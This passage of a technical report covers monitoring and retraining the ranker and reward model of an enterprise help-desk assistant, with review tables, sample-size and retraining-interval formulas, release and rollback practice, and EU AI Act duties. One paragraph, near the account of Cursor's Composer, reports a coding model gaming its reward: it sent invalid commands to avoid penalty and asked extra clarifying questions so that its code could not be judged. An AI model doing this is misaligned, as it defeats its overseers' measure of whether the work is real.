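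Retraining the reward model after every update to the generator would take too much computing, so the researchers retrain it after every *k* updates and then continue training the generator with the new version. Each time, they also reset the penalty on change to measure distance from the latest generator instead of the original one. Retraining the reward model this way needs no new ratings. Longer intervals worked better than shorter ones, and in the main experiments the researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training examples.

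A large reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences and judged the results. On a summarization task, a generator with about 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time after three rounds of the corrected method. For a generator with 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller. For example, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, replaced the large reward model as rater and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

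The evidence that the weights produced these gains is weaker. In a separate comparison with one run of each version, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, and resetting the penalty without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three, so most of the improvement came from resetting the penalty. The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. With this change alone, a pair that has become a million times as likely counts only 1.4% more.

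The method also requires the probability that the original generator would write each rated answer, and a company that rents its generator may not be able to get these probabilities. The researchers tested the method on a generator that changed gradually in training. If a company switches to an unrelated model, that model might be very unlikely to write any of the old answers, and weighting the old ratings can't show what people would think of answers unlike any they have rated.

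The same method could correct the reward model after the company retrains its ranker but keeps the same generator. If the company recorded which documents led to each rated answer, the generator's probabilities cancel out, leaving the same kind of weights that correct for exposure bias. None of the studies above tested this.

### Gains that survive a change

Several experiments suggest that a ranker can keep much of its value when another component changes. FeedbackQA's ranker still improved accuracy with a stronger retriever, and RRPO's ranker improved the answers of generators it had never trained with. If a ranker mostly learns to recognise documents that answer the question, it should also help a new generator.

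LongEval offers a similar case over time. Miyaguchi and colleagues submitted BM25 with and without a cross-encoder that reordered its results. The cross-encoder raised the score by 24% in March 2023 and by 19% in August, so it kept most of its advantage, while the systems that relied on past clicks lost about half of theirs. This is only one ranker, and its team had not trained it on Qwant's clicks, so it had learned nothing about particular pages that could go out of date. A ranker trained on employees' ratings would probably learn partly how to recognise a useful document and partly which of the company's documents people liked last year.

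The experiments with new components also changed one thing at a time and tested the ranker on questions much like its training questions. RRPO's gain nearly vanished on a harder set of questions. A new generator or retriever is therefore a good reason to test the ranker again, though the old training may well still help. A changed rule is more serious, because a ranker that learned well from ratings approving the answer "five days" will be harder to correct.

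## Reviewing a deployed ranker and deciding when to retrain it

A regular review can show whether a system's answers are getting worse and which component is responsible. Whether to retrain the ranker depends on how fast the losses are growing and how much retraining costs. By a simple calculation, a busy help desk might retrain every few weeks and a small one about once a year. Most of the measurements behind such estimates come from advertising systems and chatbots, whose operators collect far more feedback than a help desk does.

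### What to check each month

Suppose the help desk reviews its system every month. It first runs a fixed set of questions whose correct answers the personnel department has approved. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the results can't come from employees asking different questions. The department has to update the approved answers whenever a rule changes, or the test will count the new figure of seven days as a mistake.

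Over time the fixed set will look less like employees' real questions, so the company also takes a random sample of recent questions and has people grade the answers. Ordinary user ratings are a poor substitute. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early feedback on an Adobe product, 76% of interactions had no rating, and about 30% of all the feedback came from one user.

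At every review, the raters also grade the same few dozen old answers, called control items, mixed in with the new ones. These answers never change, so if approval of them falls, the raters have probably become stricter. Control items should not depend on rules that might change, since an answer that has become wrong deserves a lower grade.

Together, the three sets of grades narrow down the cause:

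| Fixed questions | Recent questions | Control items | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Worse | Steady | New kinds of question | Have experts grade answers to them |
| Worse | Worse | Steady | A change in the documents, retriever or generator | Check what the generator received |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Stricter raters | Collect new ratings |

Raters can miss factual mistakes, so experts should also check some of the answers. Adobe's annotators found errors in more than half of an early version's answers, but its users seemed to notice far fewer. Maharaj and colleagues therefore sorted errors by how they look to the user. The most serious are answers that look right but are wrong. Visible failures that the user can't get around are less serious, and errors that go away when the user rephrases the question are the mildest. By this standard, wrongly telling an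 employee that ten days carry over is worse than giving no answer.

At Adobe, trained non-experts grade large samples of real interactions, with several people on each task. Engineers who know the system study a smaller sample of errors and decide how to fix them.

Tracing an error to its source is slow. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) studied three months of ratings, 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down, of an assistant for NVIDIA's 30,000 employees. In one complaint, much like the leave question, someone had asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the system searched holiday calendars instead of the company's policies.

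Such routing errors explained only 26 of the 495 complaints, and badly reworded questions explained about 3%. The researchers left the other 91.5% unclassified, and some of those may have been ranking errors. They also had a language model look for routing errors, but only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged were real. A company that retrained its ranker whenever complaints rose would often be training the wrong component.

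### Watching the collection

Some changes are visible in the documents before anyone rates an answer. Wu and Yang propose checking a scientific collection every week and refreshing the index if

*v* > 3*v̄*, or if *s* ≥ 0.80 and *g* ≥ 0.03

where *v* is the week's rate of new documents and *v̄* is the average rate over the first four weeks. The share of indexed documents older than a chosen age is *s*. The gap *g* is the number of documents missing from the index, divided by the number already in it. The first condition catches sudden bursts, and the second catches an index that has slowly become both old and incomplete.

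On the LongEval science collection, this rule called for eight updates in 2025: two between March and May, five between June and August, and one between September and November. Bursts of new papers triggered the first seven. Wu and Yang did not test whether these updates would have improved results.

Under this rule, a help desk that normally adds ten documents a week would refresh its index after a week with 31. But the rule depends only on the number of documents, so a single page that raises the carry-over from five days to seven would not trigger a refresh. The personnel department knows about such changes in advance, so it can list the questions that a new policy affects, and the company can test them on the day the policy takes effect.

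### How many ratings it takes to notice a decline

Suppose approval falls from 80% to 77%. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a company needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

ratings in each of the two periods. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives about 2,940 ratings before and 2,940 after.

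The table shows how long two help desks would take to collect enough ratings for one period. The small one answers 1,000 questions a month and the large one 10,000 a day. Both get ratings on 0.6% of answers, the rate among Google's developers.

| Fall in approval | Ratings per period | Small help desk | Large help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 41 years | 49 days |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 4 years | 5 days |
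| 80% to 60% | 80 | 13 months | Under 2 days |

The small help desk can't rely on its users' ratings to reveal anything short of a collapse. It can learn much more by comparing old and new answers to the same questions. Suppose the system now gives a worse answer to 5% of questions and a better one to 2%, so approval has again fallen by three points. The other 93% add no random variation to the comparison, and the number of questions needed is about

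(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600

Graders only have to read the answers that changed. If they judge the old and new versions in one sitting, a gradual change in their standards can't affect the result. The company has to keep its old answers for this comparison, and the questions have to resemble those employees now ask.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Even if nothing changes, a monthly test at 5% significance will give at least one false positive in 46% of years. A single bad result should therefore lead to a closer look before retraining.

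### Calculating a retraining interval

Suppose each retraining costs *C*, including the ratings, the expert checks and the computing. After retraining, the system starts with no loss from being out of date, and then the daily loss grows by *a* every day. After *t* days the company is losing *at* a day. Over an interval of *T* days the losses add up to *aT*²/2, so the average daily cost is

*C*/*T* + *aT*/2

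Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*C*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*)

For the large help desk, suppose retraining costs 6,000 euros and each bad answer wastes 3 euros of staff time. If the share of bad answers rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the desk gives ten more bad answers each day than the day before, so *a* is 30. The best interval is √(12,000/30), or 20 days.

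| Interval | Retraining, per day | Losses, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| 20 days | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 40 days | 150 | 600 | 750 |

A rough estimate of *a* is good enough. The best interval varies with the square root of *a*, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval at most twice or half as long as the best one, which adds at most 25% to the cost. The small help desk gets about 33 questions a day, so *a* is about 0.1 and the best interval is 346 days.

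### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that losses grow steadily, and one measurement supports this over a few days. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) stopped training a model that ranks advertisements by predicting clicks, then tested it after gaps of zero to four days while still updating its records of user activity. Its advantage over the production system shrank in a nearly straight line, by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The whole advantage was 0.81% in the main test, so daily losses of that size add up quickly. However, the model learned from clicks, and advertisements change much faster than leave rules.

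Losses can also level off or jump. If the large help desk's losses stopped growing at 200 euros a day, never retraining would be cheaper, because retraining every 20 days costs 300 euros a day by itself. If a reorganisation suddenly adds 500 euros a day to the losses, retraining pays for itself in 12 days, no matter how recently the company last retrained.

The formula also assumes that retraining removes the whole loss, which requires enough new ratings. In 20 days the large help desk would collect about 1,200 ratings and the small one four, but Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000. Unless a company pays for extra grading, it may have to wait longer than the formula's interval to collect enough ratings.

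Estimating *a* is hard for the same reason, since even the large help desk needs 49 days of ratings to detect a three-point fall. The company could instead adapt the advertising test by keeping its retired rankers, running them on this month's questions, and having experts grade the answers that differ from the current ranker's.

### Research on when to retrain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the problem as a series of decisions. At each step a company either pays to retrain or accepts the errors of the model it has. They express the cost of retraining as

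α = *c* / (*eN*)

where *c* is the cost of one retraining, *e* is the cost of one error and *N* is the number of predictions per step. They then prove a limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule over *T* steps:

number of retrainings ≤ *T* − √(α/*L*)

Here *L* is the largest difference in error rate that one more step of training data can make. For the small help desk, with monthly steps, α is 6,000 / (3 × 1,000) = 2 and *L* is 0.03. The limit for a year is 12 − 8.2 = 3.8, so more than three retrainings would be a waste. This limit is loose, since the square-root formula gives only about one. It is mainly useful for ruling out retraining. If retraining cost 12,000 euros, the limit would fall below one, and the company should not retrain that year.

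Regol and colleagues also built a method that forecasts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, and accounts for the uncertainty of those forecasts. It needs records of only 10 to 20 earlier models and datasets. On seven classification datasets, two of them artificial, it had lower total costs than the alternatives they tested, including drift detectors, which trigger retraining whenever the data change noticeably. The detectors worked well when retraining was cheap but retrained far too often when it was expensive. All these tests measured accuracy against known labels, with no human ratings.

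Whether a change matters also depends on what people ask. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses an old model's expected errors on the questions it receives to calculate the cost of keeping it. If the company rewrites its relocation rules but nobody asks about them, an outdated ranker does little harm.

### Fixed schedules, triggers and continuous updating

A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan and suits slow, steady change, but a scheduled date can fall at a bad time. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) reports a significant gain from retraining a search-advertising model after a month, but warns against training from scratch on data that include an unusual day such as Labor Day. Similarly, a help-desk ranker retrained on December's questions could give too much weight to questions about leave.

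Triggers respond faster than a schedule to sudden changes, but they also react to false alarms and to changes that don't matter. For most help desks, a sensible compromise is to retrain on a slow schedule and investigate when a trigger fires. The company would then retrain early only if the ranker turned out to be at fault and the expected savings exceeded the cost of retraining.

Continuous updating removes the wait but needs a constant supply of feedback, and large models also make the computing difficult. *Lambda Learner* (2020) describes batch retraining that took 8 to 24 hours, while another batch of data accumulated, and proposes learning from small batches as they arrive. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, sending changed weights every five minutes to the computers that serve users took more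 than 60 minutes of transmission per hour. Training directly on those computers avoided the problem. A ranker with 0.3 billion parameters is easy to copy, so the supply of ratings would limit a help desk long before computing capacity did.

### How often companies have retrained

Weekly rounds were already common in early work on training chatbots from human preferences. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 typically released a new model to paid raters each week and used their choices in the next round. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 14 weekly batches totaling over a million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chatbot. It used the newest version to collect each batch so that the reward model would stay accurate for the answers it had to score. Both companies were developing new models and paying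 for the ratings, so their pace shows that weekly rounds are possible but gives little evidence of how quickly a finished system goes out of date.

Advertising systems are retrained even more often. Ploshkin and colleagues update their model every day on the previous three days of clicks. By the time the model is in use, its latest training data are one to two days old.

*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of an outdated model and outdated summaries of users' histories at Yandex. A six-month-old model lost 3.40 points of its gain in predicting clicks, while stored summaries lost 0.38 points after five days. The researchers conclude that regular retraining matters much more than frequent refreshing of the summaries. But the two periods differ in length, and per day the summaries lost value about four times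 as fast. A help desk faces a similar choice between refreshing its index and retraining its ranker, and refreshing is usually much cheaper.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the example closest to a help desk, a trial at Airbnb in which 40 customer support agents gave judgements during their normal work. For each case, an agent chose between two drafted replies, said whether they would use one, marked which of the supplied documents were relevant and named any that were missing. The agents covered more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each. Airbnb used their judgements to retrain the retriever, ranker and generator, and cut the time between updates from three months to about a week.

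The share of relevant documents among the top eight rose from 35.7% to 41.0%, compared with 39.4% after training on Airbnb's older, offline annotations. When people compared replies from the two systems, they preferred the new one 60% of the time and the old one 33%. All these judgements came from people, but the ranker learned from the agents' labels for individual documents, so Airbnb did not have to divide an answer's rating among its documents. The trial was short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agents might tire of the extra work.

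The software company Cursor has updated its coding model, Composer, much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe releasing new versions as often as every five hours. The training reward comes from users' behaviour instead of ratings, and each cycle uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their sessions. In a randomised comparison, the model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

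Fast updating also let the model learn to exploit gaps in the reward. The company had discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began sending them on difficult tasks, which avoided any penalty. It also asked more and more clarifying questions, because code that it didn't write couldn't count against it. The company saw through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward. A help desk that updated every few hours on six ratings a month would take on the same risks for almost no benefit.

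### Choosing the data for an update

A new ranker should usually learn from both old and new ratings, except for old ratings that a rule change has made wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a controlled test of adding fresh data. Anthropic trained one chatbot on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. It trained another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early models' answers, answers that a reward model had selected and answers from newer models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot. Anthropic also trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the last one.

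Training only on the newest data can make a model lose skills. Meta trained the third version of its Llama 2 chatbot only on answers sampled from the second, and that version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, although Meta gives no figures.

Airbnb tested the same choice with a search system. Mixing older annotations with new ones improved the precision of the top eight documents by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new annotations alone. The ranker did best with one part old data to two parts new. The right mix for a help desk would depend on how much its rules had changed.

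Filtering out bad labels can also help. Airbnb used a language model to look for annotations that seemed unreliable, for example because they conflicted with what the agent then told the customer. Removing 14.3% of the examples before training raised the share of relevant documents among the retriever's top 75 from 67.0% to 70.8%, but made no significant difference to the top eight.

### Testing and releasing the new ranker

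The company should first compare the new ranker with the one in use. Zhao and colleagues trained on the earliest 90% of their data and tested on the latest 10%. This is a fairer test than a random split because a deployed ranker always handles questions asked after its training. The help desk can run both rankers on its fixed questions and on a recent sample. Where the answers differ, the personnel department can grade them without knowing which ranker was used for each. The help desk should also check separately for factual errors and for problems in small groups, such as employees with older contracts.

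If the new ranker passes, a small share of employees can use it first. Ploshkin and colleagues gave the new and old models 6% of the traffic each for seven days and kept each user on the same model throughout. A month after the full release, they returned some users to the old model for comparison and confirmed the gains. This second test can reveal whether an improvement was only temporary.

A trial like this detects small effects only in a very busy system. If the small help desk gave the new ranker a tenth of its questions, the first rating would take almost two months to arrive. The help desk can still use the trial to find missing answers, long delays and other breakdowns, while experts read a sample of the replies. It should also record which ranker selected the documents for each answer, because the trial's ratings will otherwise be hard to use in training.

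Shukla and colleagues recommend staged releases and a defined rollback procedure. The company should decide beforehand what result would lead to a rollback like OpenAI's with GPT-4o, and who can order one. A ranker is simple to restore if the company has kept the old weights and settings. A retriever also needs its old index, because the old network generally doesn't work with vectors from the new one.

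### Fixes that don't require retraining

Often a simpler fix than retraining will solve the problem. If employees are getting last year's rule from document B, removing it from the index takes minutes and works for every question at once. When a new filter at Adobe began blocking legitimate questions, the team couldn't quickly make it more accurate, so they let users override it, which reduced the wrong refusals to a minor annoyance.

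The company can also store users' corrections and look them up when answering later questions. Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, built such a system, FLARE, at Intel. When a user comments on an answer, a language model turns the comment into a factual statement, advice on style or both, and stores the result with the question. When someone later asks a similar question, the system gives the stored correction to the generator along with the usual documents. A single correction can take effect as soon as the system processes it, without changing any model's weights.

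On 30 trivia questions about recent events, FLARE raised the average score from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. People had written the corrections, but a language model graded the answers. A second test used 210 comments that Intel's staff and customers had left over the course of a year when they disliked an answer about wireless technology. The researchers reworded 80 of the original questions. FLARE found relevant feedback for 95% of them, but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer did not use a certain model, but the new answer still listed it.

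The test questions closely followed ones that people had already commented on, so the results are weak evidence about questions without any feedback. FLARE also gives every stored comment the same weight, regardless of its age or author. At the help desk, a correction that was useful last year, such as "five days, not ten", would mislead people once the rule changed to seven. The company would have to review stored corrections along with its documents, and the personnel department should approve each correction before the system uses it.

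Stored corrections suit isolated facts. Retraining is more likely to help if the ranker makes the same kind of mistake on many subjects, such as preferring long documents to current ones.

### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act imposes its main monitoring duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These generally include systems that rank job applicants or evaluate employees' performance, but probably not a help desk that only explains leave rules. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance, and must carry it out for as long as the system is in use. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and report serious problems.

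The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later training data. This happens when a ranker learns only from documents it already ranks highly. A substantial change to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not. A provider that expects to retrain regularly therefore has good reason to describe its retraining procedure in that first assessment.

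The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that may be covered should check the dates in the current text. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies separate rules to the largest search engines. Since 2023 it has required Google to assess the risks of its search service, including its ranking algorithms, at least once a year.
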